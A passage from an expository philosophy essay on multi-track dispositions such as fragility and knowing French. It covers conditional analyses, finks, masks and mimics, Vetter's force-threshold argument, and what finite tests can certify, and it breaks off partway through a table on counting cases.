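# Multi-track dispositions such as "can do X", and whether finite tests can certify them

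## What a multi-track disposition is, and what a test of one must establish

A multi-track disposition is a property, such as knowing French or being able to add, that shows itself in many ways in many different situations. Most words for skill, character and understanding refer to such properties, and so do some words for materials, such as "hard". Teachers, employers and other testers have to judge whether someone or something has such a property from a small sample of the behavior it covers.

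In an oral examination, an examiner asks a candidate forty questions in French, hears forty fitting replies, and concludes that the candidate knows French. This conclusion goes beyond the forty exchanges, which took place in one room on one morning, on topics the examiner chose. It implies that the candidate can also answer a forty-first question, read newspapers they have never opened, and follow telephone calls nobody has made. It should also still be true that night, when the candidate is asleep and not using French.

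A *disposition* is a property that consists in, or shows itself in, how a thing would or could behave; fragility is the usual example. The *stimulus* is the situation that triggers the disposition, and the *manifestation* is the behaviour that shows it. For a fragile glass, a knock is a stimulus and shattering is a manifestation. Each pairing of a stimulus with a manifestation is a *track*. A glass may stay fragile for a century without anyone knocking it, so even a full record of what a thing has done may not be enough to determine which dispositions it has.

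### One track and many

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) called brittleness and the habit of smoking a pipe single-track dispositions, because each shows itself in nearly the same behaviour every time and can be described in one sentence. Brittle glass would fly into fragments if something struck or strained it. A pipe smoker tends to fill, light and draw on a pipe when he is not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. Most of the higher-grade dispositions people have can instead be exercised in "indefinitely heterogeneous" ways. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking and thinking in a great range of situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because that pride is not a tendency to perform any one type of act.

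Objects and animals also have multi-track dispositions. A hard object resists deformation, but it also makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts anyone who runs into it, and makes a rubber ball bounce. Ryle thought that fully spelling out what it means to call an animal "gregarious" would take an infinite series of if-then statements.

Ordinary grammar reflects the difference. A baker can be baking, but a grocer is never "grocing"; he is selling sugar or weighing tea. *The Concept of Mind* describes a theorist who expects every profession to have its own single activity. He would never find a solicitor "solicitoring", and might conclude that it went on behind locked doors. Knowing French is similar, because an examiner can observe someone reading, answering, translating and laughing at the right moment, but no single act of knowing French. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher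 Daniel Dennett makes a comparison with a bank account. The balance on a statement expresses what the bank is disposed to do, rather than describing a heap of coins in a vault. The bank will honour payments up to a certain sum, charge at a certain rate and release notes from a machine on request, and these dispositions belong to an indefinitely large system of connected if-thens.

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle uses knowing French as an example. On his account, to say that a sleeping man knows French is to say that he responds pertinently, acts appropriately or translates correctly if someone addresses him in French or shows him a French newspaper. Ryle then adds that this is too precise. Nobody withdraws the claim because the man fails to respond when drunk, absent-minded or in a panic, or because he cannot follow highly technical treatises. People expect only that he will "ordinarily cope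 pretty well with the majority of ordinary" French tasks. That phrase leaves vague on which occasions he must cope, how well, and with what proportion of tasks. Ryle accepted the vagueness because the expression is useful as it stands. An examination needs more precision, because somebody has to decide which tasks are ordinary and what counts as coping pretty well before forty replies can count for or against anything.

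The line between single-track and multi-track dispositions is also less firm than Ryle's examples suggest. Even fragile things can shatter, splinter, break in two or collapse, and they can do so when struck, twisted or shaken. A stricter definition counts a disposition as multi-track when no single conditional fully and adequately characterises it. Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that far more dispositions meet this definition than philosophers had supposed.

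### The simple conditional analysis

Both Ryle's single tracks and his infinite series consist of if-then statements, so it matters what one such statement amounts to. The standard starting point is the *simple conditional analysis*, in which S stands for a stimulus and M for a manifestation:

x is disposed to M when S if and only if x would M if S were the case.

The word "would" is essential because the right-hand side must be a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would happen if something were the case. If it were the plain conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its if-clause is false, an iron pot that is never put under stress would count as fragile, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) point out in *Dispositions and Powers*. On the usual account, a counterfactual conditional is true if its then-clause holds in the closest possible worlds where its if-clause holds.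 These worlds are the ways things could have gone that satisfy the if-clause and otherwise differ least from how things did go. If the if-clause is actually true, the closest such world is the actual one.

A candidate's reply to a question therefore settles the corresponding conditional outright. The conditionals for questions the examiner didn't ask depend on how the candidate would have replied, which the examiner cannot observe, and they make up nearly all of the French that the certificate covers.

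The conditional analysis applies directly only to dispositions whose names specify a stimulus and a manifestation, such as the disposition to break when struck. "Fragile" and "knows French" specify neither. David Lewis therefore proposed first translating the everyday word into one or more explicit dispositions and then analysing those by conditionals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains. The translation is easy for water-solubility, but it is most of the problem for "knows French", because nobody has a complete list of the dispositions involved.

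Two articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy differ on whether Ryle held the simple conditional analysis. *Dispositions* lists him among the analysis's explicit supporters, while *Gilbert Ryle* says he offered no programme for translating talk about the mind into conditionals. *The Concept of Mind* gives some support to each reading. Ryle wrote there that being brittle just is being bound or likely to break in such and such conditions, but he gave a conditional for knowing French and immediately withdrew it.

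### Finks, masks and mimics

Even for a single track the analysis runs into counterexamples, and each of them is also a way for a test to go wrong.

The philosopher Charlie Martin introduced the *fink*, a device that gives an object a disposition, or removes it, when the disposition is tested. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. The wire would conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is already live. A fink can also work the other way, like a fuse, and shut off a live wire at the moment of contact. In either case, the touch reveals only the wire's state after the test began. Examinations can have the same fault. A quick candidate who has never met the French subjunctive can pick it up from the examiner's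 first few questions and use it correctly by the tenth, having learned during the examination some of what it was meant to detect.

A *mask* stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it. A fragile glass in good packing material would not break if struck, and a poison does no harm to someone who has also taken the antidote. Friend and Kimpton-Nye write such cases as equations over variables that are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let P record whether a substance is poisonous, I whether someone swallows it, A whether an antidote goes with it, and H whether harm follows:

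H = P × I × (1 − A)

If someone swallows the substance and comes to no harm, then I is 1 and H is 0, so by the equation either the substance is not poisonous or there was an antidote. The test alone cannot show which. Ryle's excuses for the man who knows French but fails to show it (he is asleep, drunk or in a panic) are masks, though Ryle listed them decades before philosophers used the word in this sense. A candidate who knows French well may give a wrong answer because he is terrified.

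With a *mimic* the error runs in the opposite direction, since a mimic produces the typical behaviour in a thing that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile, makes a distinctive sound when something strikes it, and a man who hates styrofoam, within earshot, rushes over and tears it apart. So the dish would break if struck. Write F for whether the dish is fragile, S for whether something strikes it, O for whether the hater overhears, and B for whether it breaks. In the same notation:

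B = (F + O − F × O) × S

The bracket equals 1 if the dish is fragile, or the hater overhears, or both, so a blow followed by a break shows only that at least one of these holds. The candidate with an accomplice whispering through an earpiece is a mimic of this kind. So is one who got the forty questions beforehand and memorized the replies. Ryle has a similar case, in which a schoolboy thinking about cricket gives by rote the same answer to a multiplication problem that another boy works out.

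Luck can also make a thing seem to have a disposition it lacks. Friend and Kimpton-Nye report Alan Hájek's point that, in chancy cases, a thing that is not disposed to respond in a certain way may happen to do so on the one occasion when the stimulus occurs. The actual world is then the closest one in which the stimulus occurs, so the conditional is true. For example, if a candidate guesses the answer to question twelve correctly, it is true that the candidate would answer question twelve correctly if asked, but the guess does not improve the candidate's French.

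Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that these cases refute the analysis. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing, and that the matching conditional for this second disposition is true. A drawback of their view is that two glasses with identical molecular structures differ in their dispositions because one of them is in a box. Lewis instead added the condition that the object must have some intrinsic property (one that does not depend on its surroundings) that would join with the stimulus in causing the manifestation if the object kept that property for long enough after the stimulus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this handles finks, because the wire on the fuse would conduct if it kept its free electrons. It does not handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure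 throughout and still fails to break.

Friend and Kimpton-Nye object to writing the exclusions into the stimulus (struck, but not in packing, in a vat of honey, or incredibly slowly) because the list has no end and nobody learns it in learning the word "fragile". Replacing the list with "so long as nothing interferes" may be circular, since we may need to know what the disposition is before we can tell what interferes with it.

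When an ability fails to show, people ordinarily seem to judge firmly that it is masked rather than lost. Nobody thinks that a candidate loses their French on entering the examination room and regains it on leaving. But Choi's reading does fit the narrow disposition to answer well under exactly the background conditions of the test, namely the room, the wording and the time allowed. The forty replies directly exhibit this narrow disposition.

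### Abilities and their exercise

Knowing French is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abilities treats dispositions as a related topic, at least nominally distinct. On a popular view, to be able to do something is to be disposed to do it if one tries. This view has the problems described in the last few paragraphs, since masks and mimics can arise for trying as easily as for striking.

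"Can" also has several senses, as examples in *The Concept of Mind* show. John Doe can swim because he has learned and not forgotten. Another swimmer can swim because the doctor no longer forbids it. The first example ascribes what philosophers now call a *general ability*, which a person keeps from one occasion to the next. The second concerns a *specific ability*, which is what a person can do on a particular occasion. A pianist with no piano in reach has the general ability to play but lacks the specific one, and the same is true of a French speaker with laryngitis and the ability to speak French. An examination takes place on one occasion, but the certificate ascribes a general ability. Luck and mimics aside, a pass shows what the candidate could do on that occasion. A fail, even when the candidate tried hard, may show only that something was missing on that occasion.

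*Competence* is having an ability, while *performance* is what someone actually does on an occasion. The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used them while denying that knowledge of a language is an ability. Performance often falls short of competence, but some mistakes are evidence of competence. As Ryle wrote, "Mistakes are exercises of competences"; only someone who has at least partly mastered Russian can take a Russian sentence in the wrong sense. Similarly, a learner who says *j'ai allé* instead of *je suis allé* must have some grasp of how French forms its past tense. A marking scheme that records only right and wrong loses this evidence.

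Having an ability is compatible with sometimes failing. *The Concept of Mind* takes "he can solve anagrams" to mean that he will succeed "reasonably often even without the aid of luck", and adds that anyone who can spell must also be able to misspell. So two bad replies out of forty do not refute a claim of ability, and one good reply is not enough to establish it.

### What it takes to certify

To *certify* a disposition is to use finitely many tests, together with stated assumptions, to justify a claim about untested cases. It helps to distinguish what "the candidate knows French" means from what makes it true, and both from what evidence justifies an examiner in asserting it.

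The simple conditional analysis is a proposed definition of what disposition terms mean, and finks and masks count against it. But people correctly judged who knew French long before anyone proposed a definition, and they still do.

On many views, the ascription is true because of a *causal basis*, an internal state of the thing that explains why it responds as it does. Friend and Kimpton-Nye use sleeping drugs to illustrate the gap between meaning and basis. Calling a medicine soporific only means that it makes people drowsy. Calling it an opioid begins to explain why, and other drugs may be soporific for other reasons. Similarly, two people may both know French because of rather different brain states. Ryle wanted no such basis in the account. In *The Concept of Mind*, he describes a dispositional statement as an "inference-ticket", which licenses a move from "he read the French telegram"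 to "he understood it". He is right that people use such tickets without having found any hidden state behind them, so an examiner need not look inside the candidate. But looking inside can still be useful. Someone who knows what in a copper wire carries the current can say how untested lengths of copper will behave, and has better grounds for saying so than a record of past tests could give.

Ryle's main example of how to weigh the evidence is a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To tell whether it was luck or skill, Ryle would look at the soldier's next shots, his past record, his explanations and excuses, and the advice he gives his neighbour about the wind. He says that "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances" generally settles the matter beyond reasonable doubt. The mix of performances is important. Twenty more shots at the same range in still air would add less than one shot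 in a crosswind and a sensible remark about refraction, because luck or a drilled routine might account for the twenty but would be unlikely to account for success under changed conditions. This is good advice, and examiners follow it when they move from the weather to politics to a misprinted menu. But Ryle gives no rule for how many performances are enough or how varied they must be, and no argument that the ones observed are representative of the rest.

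In issuing the certificate, the examiner therefore relies on the forty replies and also assumes that nobody was prompting the candidate, that the questions had not leaked, and that a person who can handle these forty questions can handle most ordinary French. An invigilator can check the first two assumptions. The third is about French that the test didn't cover, so the examiner needs some other reason to believe it.

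## Reducing many tracks to conditionals by disjunction or conjunction

Forty good replies can only be evidence for a definite claim about the rest of French, and so far that claim has been vague. Ryle spoke of an infinite series of if-then statements. If "and" joins them, the candidate would cope with every question in the series, whereas if "or" joins them, it is enough that he would cope with one. The "or" can also go inside a single statement, as in "if someone struck or heated or dropped the vase, it would break". The choice affects which things have the disposition and what finitely many tests could establish about them.

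### Four ways to combine the tracks

Let S □→ M stand for the counterfactual conditional "if S were the case, x would M", with numbers to tell one stimulus or manifestation from another. The combinations are:

- one conditional with a disjunctive stimulus: (S₁ or S₂ or …) □→ M
- one conditional with a disjunctive manifestation: S □→ (M₁ or M₂ or …)
- a disjunction of whole conditionals: (S₁ □→ M₁) or (S₂ □→ M₂) or …
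- a conjunction of whole conditionals: (S₁ □→ M₁) and (S₂ □→ M₂) and …

A conditional with a disjunctive stimulus is easily confused with a conjunction of conditionals. "If you drop or heat that vase, it will break" normally means that dropping it would break it and that heating it would too. Tugby (2010), in *Pandispositionalism*, relies on this reading. Building on Alexander Bird's work, he goes through eight kinds of disposition that have "and" or "or" in the stimulus, the manifestation or both. He rewrites a disposition with a disjunctive stimulus as a conjunction of single-track dispositions, one for each stimulus.

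On the closest-worlds account of counterfactuals, separate conditionals for each track entail a single conditional with a disjunctive antecedent, but not the other way round. If dropping the vase would break it and heating it would break it, then "if someone dropped or heated it, it would break" is also true, because the closest worlds where either happens are all among the closest dropping worlds or the closest heating worlds. But suppose dropping the vase would break it and heating it would not, and the vase stands on a high shelf, far from any stove, so that heating is the more remote possibility. The closest worlds where someone drops or heats it are then all worlds where someone drops it, so the disjunctive conditional is true even though "if someone heated it, it would break" is false.

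Disjunctive manifestations are common in examinations. A French speaker who hears someone ask the time might reply *il est midi*, or *midi pile*, or that he has no watch. A marking key that lists the acceptable replies gives a disjunctive manifestation for one question. Bird and Tugby would also like to avoid this form, at least among basic properties. Tugby imagines a dilapidated house that withstands one blow and later collapses under an identical one. Crediting the house with a single disposition to stand or collapse would explain nothing. More plausibly, its structure weakened between the blows, and it went from being disposed to stand to being disposed to collapse. It therefore has only one of these two dispositions at any given time.

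This is harder to maintain for an isotope that only sometimes decays when a neutron hits it, if no internal change explains the difference. Tugby turns to Charlie Martin's suggestion that such a particle "flutters" between several dispositions, each with a single manifestation. This keeps every disposition single-track, but the pattern of decays would look the same whether or not the particle flutters, so it is hard to see what test could support the suggestion.

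A conditional with "or" on both sides does not pair each question with its answer. Suppose a man gives his name when asked the time, and gives the time when asked his name. The conditional "if someone asked him the time or his name, he would give the time or his name" is true of him. Tugby's rewriting of the doubly disjunctive form has the same problem, because it allows either manifestation to go with either stimulus. A conditional that joins all the questions in French with "or", and all the answers likewise, would therefore be true of people who never answer the question they hear.

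### One conditional for all fragile things

Vetter sets out what it would take for a single conditional to be enough. Let D be a disposition. The conditional "if x were S, x would M" adequately characterises D by itself only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Every object that has D would, other things being equal, M if it were S.
2. Whenever an object that has D manifests D, it does so by M-ing, and it is S at that time or was S earlier.

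Condition 1 requires the conditional to be true of every object that has the disposition D, and condition 2 requires it to cover every event in which D is manifested. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes finks and masks, so the argument does not depend on them. If no conditional meets both conditions, D is multi-track.

Fragility is Vetter's main example. A glass may break when a spoon hits it, when it falls on the floor, when a soprano sings at it, or under steady pressure. Old parchment may break at a touch, and an old wooden chair may split when someone moves it somewhere warmer or colder.

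A single conditional could use just one stimulus from this list, such as "If a hammer hit x, x would break." This is plausibly true of every fragile thing, so it may well meet condition 1. It fails condition 2 because it leaves out most of the breakings that manifest fragility. If a glass broke when hit with a spoon, for example, the breaking would not count as a manifestation of its fragility under this definition.

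The alternative is to generalise. Let "stressed" mean "hit with a spoon, or dropped, or sung to by a soprano, or moved to a different temperature, or subjected to anything else that ever triggers a fragile object to break". "If x were stressed, x would break" covers all the breakings it should, but it fails condition 1, because a fragile vase carried into a warmer room has been stressed and does not break. Adding "other things being equal" does not help. Finks and masks interfere after the right stimulus has arrived, but nothing has interfered with this vase, which has not met anything that would break it.

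Vetter explains this failure with the closest-worlds account. The general conditional is true only if the vase breaks in all the closest worlds where it undergoes some stress or other, and those may include worlds where someone only changes its temperature. This may be because the vase is fragile. People who know that a knock would break it take more care not to knock it than not to warm it, so the worlds where it gets knocked may be more remote.

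This dilemma comes from *qualitative diversity*, the variety in the kinds of stimulus. Many philosophers had accepted that this variety makes everyday dispositions such as fragility multi-track, and had turned to more explicit ones, such as the disposition to break if struck. Vetter's more original argument is that these are multi-track too, although they look single-track because they specify one kind of stimulus.

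### Why a threshold does not help

Blows differ in force, and a vase that breaks under one may survive another. Vetter calls this *quantitative diversity*. One of her vases, Ming, breaks under any blow of 5 newtons or more and under no weaker one. A more delicate vase, Meissen, breaks at 1 newton or more. Amphora is slightly less fragile than Ming. Vetter gives no figure for it, so this report uses 6 newtons as an illustration. All three count as fragile in a setting where the minimum force needed to break a fragile vase ranges from 0.1 to 10 newtons.

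| Force of the blow | Meissen | Ming | Amphora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 newtons | survives | survives | survives |
| 2 newtons | breaks | survives | survives |
| 5 newtons | breaks | breaks | survives |
| 8 newtons | breaks | breaks | breaks |

The earlier dilemma applies here too. A conditional that specifies one exact force, say 8.35 newtons, leaves out every case where the object breaks under a different force. "If something struck x, x would break" covers all those cases, but it is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons.

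Unlike spoons and sopranos, however, forces can be ordered, so the conditional could include a threshold: x would break if struck with a force of at least n newtons. Vetter tries thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 5 newtons. At 0.1 newtons, the conditional is false of all three vases, because a blow of 0.5 newtons meets the threshold but breaks none of them. At 10 newtons, it is true of all three, but then Ming's breaking under 8 newtons does not manifest its fragility, and the only breakings that count are those under blows that would break sturdier things too. At 5 newtons, the conditional fits Ming exactly, but it is false of Amphora, which survives a blow of exactly 5 newtons, and it leaves out Meissen's breaking under 2 newtons.

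Replacing the minimum force with a maximum does no better, even though weak blows are enough to break fragile things. The conditional would then be "x would break if a blow of at most n newtons struck it". If n is 10, this is false of Ming, because Ming survives a 2-newton blow. If n is 0.1, it is not true even of the most delicate vase. A range from 0.1 to 10 newtons also fails, because only the most delicate vases would break at every force in that range.

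The argument depends only on the fact that blows come in degrees. Vetter concludes that any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees is infinitely multi-track, and adds that she has yet to see an ordinary disposition without such a stimulus. A substance can be in more or less water for a longer or shorter time, and people can provoke an irascible man more or less fiercely. The same applies to French, since people speak it faster or slower, in longer or shorter sentences, over more or less noise. The only exceptions are dispositions with an exact stimulus, such as the disposition to break under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, and hardly anyone ascribes those.

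A disjunction of whole conditionals handles the vases much better. An example is the claim that, for some force of at most 10 newtons, a blow of exactly that force would break x. This is true of Meissen because a blow of 1 newton would break it, of Ming because a blow of 5 would, and of Amphora because a blow of 6 would. It is false of an anvil. Any blow of up to 10 newtons that breaks a vase makes one of the disjuncts true, so the disjunction covers all the breakings that the thresholds left out. This does not contradict Vetter's result, because an infinite disjunction is not a single conditional. The disjunction is also close to her own proposal that a fragile thing is one that can break easily.

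For French, however, the disjunction fails, because a tourist or a parrot that would answer *bonjour* with *bonjour* satisfies it. One fitting reply is not enough to show that someone knows a language, although breaking once under a light blow is enough to show that a vase was fragile.

### Joining the tracks with "and"

If "or" makes the claim to know French too weak, the natural remedy is to use "and" instead. On the conjunctive reduction, a thing has a multi-track disposition if and only if the conditional for every track is true of it. This allows any number of stimuli and keeps each with its own manifestation, so the man who gives his name when someone asks the time no longer counts as knowing French, but it also requires someone to decide which conditionals to include.

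Suppose the list for "fragile" contains every conditional that holds of at least one of the three vases. It then covers every force from 1 newton, where Meissen breaks, upwards. Ming does not break at 2 newtons and Amphora does not break at 5, so only Meissen counts as fragile, although all three vases are. Suppose instead that the list contains only the conditionals that hold of all three. It then starts at 6 newtons and every vase satisfies it, but Ming's breaking under 5 newtons and Meissen's under 2 no longer count as displays of fragility. Vetter aimed her dilemma at single conditionals, but it also applies to lists, since a complete list excludes some fragile things and a shared list omits some genuine manifestations of fragility.

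The dilemma is sharper for a language, because French speakers can't be ranked from less to more able. Take a pharmacist in Lyon, a hockey commentator in Montreal and a nine-year-old in Dakar, all of whom know French. The pharmacist can follow a leaflet on dosage, the commentator can describe a *mise en échec* (a body check), and the child knows playground words that neither adult has heard. None of them, and almost certainly nobody else, can do everything that some French speaker can do in French. All three can do what every French speaker can do, but that list covers little more than greetings, prices, directions and simple news, and considering more speakers can only shorten it. It also leaves out reading the leaflet, which is as much a use of the pharmacist's French as buying bread.

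A defender of conjunction could give each speaker a separate list, so that someone knows French if all the conditionals on at least one of these lists are true of them. This is a disjunction of conjunctions. It works for the vases, since each vase has a list that starts at its own breaking point, and a list qualifies if it starts at 10 newtons or below. French has no comparable scale, so the defender needs another rule to exclude the tourist's very short list without excluding the child's. The obvious rule, that a list qualifies if it belongs to someone who knows French, is circular.

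Requiring every conditional on the list to be true also excludes people who know French but occasionally misgender a noun. Weakening each conditional to "would probably reply fittingly" allows for these slips, but not for words a speaker has never learned.

### The case for single tracks

Conjunction is more convincing as an account of what one particular object has than of what a word means. Vetter points out that an object can have many of the single-track dispositions behind a multi-track one at once, whereas nothing can be two shades of a colour, such as crimson and scarlet, all over at the same time. Ming is disposed to break under exactly 6 newtons, under exactly 7, and under exactly 7.5, so a conjunction is the right way to describe the dispositions of Ming alone.

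Bird uses the same thought to argue that multi-track dispositions are not basic. Tugby reports that Bird takes both electric charge and knowing French to be conjunctions of single-track dispositions, and holds that the conjuncts are closer to being fundamental. A fundamental property does not break down into anything simpler, so a conjunction of dispositions is not fundamental.

Tugby works this out for mass. By Newton's law, a body of mass M₁ attracts a body of mass M₂ at distance r with the force

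F = G × M₁ × M₂ / r²

where G is the gravitational constant. Let M₁ be 1,000 kilograms. The body will then attract a 100-kilogram body 10 metres away with a force of 1,000 G newtons, and a 500-kilogram body at the same distance with 5,000 G newtons. Each choice of M₂ and r gives a conditional with one exact stimulus and one exact manifestation. On this view, to have a mass of 1,000 kilograms is to have all the corresponding single-track dispositions.

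Mass suits the conjunctive reduction unusually well. Everything with a mass of 1,000 kilograms satisfies exactly the same conditionals, so the complete list is also the shared one. One formula also generates the whole list, however long. Fragile vases differ among themselves in which conditionals they satisfy, as do French speakers, and nobody has a formula that generates the conditionals for French.

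Even for mass and charge, the order of priority is open to dispute. Vetter argues that physics gives us reason to put the general property first. The law for the force between two electric charges holds for any charges at any distance, and what happens between two electrons at one exact distance follows from it. If the exact dispositions came first, it would be puzzling that infinitely many properties all fit one mathematical function. *Potentiality Chapter 2 (Vetter)*, from the research project Metaphysics of Entanglement, summarises a later version of her argument, which adds that one general disposition is preferable to infinitely many specific ones that play the same role. Nancy Cartwright goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that capacities such as charge, which are much like multi-track dispositions, are real properties, and that scientific laws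 express what capacities there are and how they work together.

The dispute also affects what testers can infer from a few measurements. If a 1,000-kilogram mass is one property that gives rise to many forces, testers can measure it by measuring a few of those forces. If it is only a collection of separate dispositions, each unmeasured force is a further fact, and it is less clear why the measured forces should be a guide to it.

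A more radical view is that only single-track dispositions are real and "fragile" is merely an umbrella term for a bunch of them. Vetter suggests that Brian Ellis seems to hold this view, citing his 2001 book. *Dispositional essentialism*, an earlier article by Ellis and Lierse (1994), partly conflicts with that reading. Ellis and Lierse deny that fragility is a natural property. Vases, ecosystems, personalities and fabrics can all be fragile without sharing any intrinsic property, and people class them together only because they all need careful handling. Ellis and Lierse also see no principled way to unite the various tracks of fragility into a single disposition from a list of conditionals alone. But they are glad that philosophers have not responded by recognising only single-track dispositions, one for each conditional, because this would create more properties than a scientific view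 of the world has use for. They prefer to identify a disposition with an enduring property of the thing, which makes the conditionals true, and to give up defining the disposition by a list of conditionals.

E. J. Lowe, in *Powers*, denies that dispositions are multi-track. He holds that each power ultimately has just one fundamental type of manifestation. John Heil suggests that an electron's charge might dispose it both to repel other electrons and to attract positrons. Lowe asks in reply what criterion makes these two dispositions the same power. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most metaphysicians accept multi-track dispositions, but Lowe's question still needs an answer, and it is hard to find one in the conditionals themselves.

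Lowe can deal with apparent counterexamples by splitting the power, as with the electron, or by finding a description that covers all the manifestations. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, gives the example of a rubber band that can stretch by two, three or five centimetres and spring back. Lowe would not count this as genuine multi-tracking, because "stretching and returning to shape" covers every case. Neil Williams has argued against this treatment, and attributes all the stretchings to one multi-track power.

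The ability to use French can be split into reading, listening, speaking and writing, which many language examinations mark separately. But reading French is itself as varied as the newspapers, menus and contracts there are to read, so the splitting would have to go on. Every exercise of French can instead be described as responding fittingly to French. This single description doesn't reduce the testing needed, because what counts as fitting differs from one question to the next, and an examiner still needs a marking key for each.

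### Lewis's two steps

David Lewis's method in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) offers the conjunctive reduction a different kind of support. He first translates the everyday word into explicit dispositions, and only then analyses those by conditionals. He attributes many apparent problems about dispositions to the translation. For example, a poison is roughly a substance disposed to cause death if ingested, but a better definition adds "without its antidote". Lewis holds that this correction concerns the word "poison", not dispositions in general. Words also differ in what they require of the manifestation. People rightly call HIV a lethal virus, even though it does not itself interfere with the processes that keep a person alive, but weakens the defences against other pathogens, which then kill. "Fragile", however, requires a certain direct and standard process, so a styrofoam dish torn apart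 by someone who hates styrofoam is not fragile in the ordinary sense, or at least it would be misleading to call it so.

Alan Hájek argues in *Minkish dispositions* that finks show only that one cannot go straight from the everyday word for a disposition to a conditional, and are not counterexamples to analysing an explicit disposition by a conditional.

A defender of conjunction can separate translating "knows French" from analysing the dispositions in the translation. The translation may be long and untidy, and may vary with the setting, but each item on it would be an explicit disposition with one stimulus and one manifestation, so the analysis could stay simple. Translating the term separately for each setting also removes some apparent tracks that are really separate dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against calling "poisonous" multi-track just because a substance can be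 poisonous to humans, dogs or birds, since the word refers to different dispositions in different conversations. "Knows French" shifts in the same way between a hotel that needs a receptionist and a publisher that needs a translator. Once the employer is specified, the lists for different candidates will have more in common.

But Vetter's argument about the vases already held the setting fixed, and it still worked. She objects that Lewis, and later philosophers who follow him in this, only move the difficulty. "Disposed to break if struck" is already an explicit disposition, the sort the translation is supposed to produce, and it is infinitely multi-track. To reach dispositions that really have one track, the translation would have to specify exact forces. For French, it would have to specify exact sentences, at exact speeds, in particular voices, and no examiner could write down such a list.

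### What a test could prove or refute

Suppose, though, that somebody had the list of conditionals, and that the object does not change between test cases. If we also ignore finks, masks, mimics and luck, success on a test case shows that the conditional for that case is true, and failure shows that it is false. What a test can establish then depends on whether the conditionals are joined by "or" or by "and".

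A conjunction is false if any of its members is false, so one failure refutes it. To prove it, a tester must get a success on every member, which is feasible if the list is short. For instance, a tester could try a calculator on all 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. With an infinite list, any finite number of successes leaves infinitely many conditionals untested, and a failure on one of those is still possible unless the tested conditionals entail them.

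A disjunction of conditionals, by contrast, is true if any member is true, so one success proves it. Refuting it requires a failure on every member, which no finite set of tests can provide if the range is infinite. Suppose an unfamiliar vase survives separate blows of exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 newtons. The conditionals for 9.5 newtons and all the other forces in between remain untested, and it is logically possible that any of them is true.

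A potter whose vase survived a blow of 10 newtons would not worry about 9.5, because anyone who works with pots believes that if a blow breaks a vase, a harder one would have too. Given that belief, surviving 10 newtons rules out breaking at any lower force, and breaking at 5 newtons establishes infinitely many conditionals about stronger blows. The blows support these conclusions only when combined with what the potter knows about pots in general.

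With either a disjunction or a conjunction, a test result counts only if the case tested is on the list. The pharmacist's failure to understand *mise en échec* refutes the conjunction only if that phrase is part of the French she has to know. The tourist's *bonjour* proves the disjunction only if exchanging greetings is one of its members. So an examiner who treats a wrong answer as a refutation has already settled part of the translation that Lewis's method leaves open.

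The single conditional with a disjunctive stimulus is stranger, because its truth can depend on which test the tester chooses, even when the object is the same. As with any counterfactual whose if-clause comes true, a single trial settles it. When someone strikes Ming with 8 newtons, it is true on that occasion that Ming would break if something struck it. If the same person had struck the vase with 2 newtons instead, it would have been false. An examiner could likewise wish a candidate good morning in French and so make it true that he would reply fittingly if someone spoke French to him. Reading out a French patent application instead could make it false.

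Untested conditionals also matter when an examiner compares candidates. Carruth observes that two multi-track powers may share almost all their tracks and differ only in their response to some highly unusual stimulus, which observers rarely or never see. Likewise, two candidates could give the same forty replies, and the same replies to everything else anyone is likely to ask, and still satisfy different conjunctions of conditionals.

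Most real results are mixed. Suppose a candidate gives fitting replies to thirty-eight of forty questions, and a tourist to only one. If all forty questions are on the list, the conjunction is false of both people and the disjunction is true of both. Examiners pass the candidate and fail the tourist, so what they mean by knowing French must take into account how many questions a person can answer, or how easily, which neither the conjunction nor the disjunction does.

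## "Can" as possibility, and as success in enough cases

Philosophers have based accounts of dispositions on both "how many" and "how easily". David Manley and Ryan Wasserman count situations. Vetter starts from what a thing can easily do, though she also ends up counting.

### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) raises five problems for conditional analyses besides finks and masks, including the Achilles' heel. A sturdy concrete block survives almost any fall, but it breaks if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and force. Making the stimulus more precise doesn't help, because the conditions specified might be the ones that break the block. Conversely, a crystal glass could survive one precise kind of fall and break in all the others. The block is not fragile and the glass is, so a fragile thing must satisfy more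 than one precise conditional, but it need not satisfy all of them.

Their own analysis asks for something in between:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is one fully specific way for the stimulus C to occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a C-case specifies everything causally relevant to whether x will M. For a falling glass, that includes the height, the angle, the hardness of the floor and any packing. For a question in French, it includes the sentence, the voice, the noise in the room and whether the listener is sober.

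On this account, dispositions come in degrees, since one glass can break in a larger proportion of cases than another. The proportion required depends on context, so a cup may count as fragile among camping gear but not among champagne glasses. Masks pose little problem for this account. A glass in a padded box would survive a blow, but it still counts as fragile because it would break in plenty of the cases where something strikes it without the box.

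With a finite set of cases, the proportion is easy to calculate. Suppose a student learned French from books, a cook learned it in restaurant kitchens, and only six cases matter. Each case has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

| Case | Student | Cook | Equal weights | Kitchen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a train ticket | succeeds | succeeds | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| Reading a lease | succeeds | fails | 1/6 | 0.05 |
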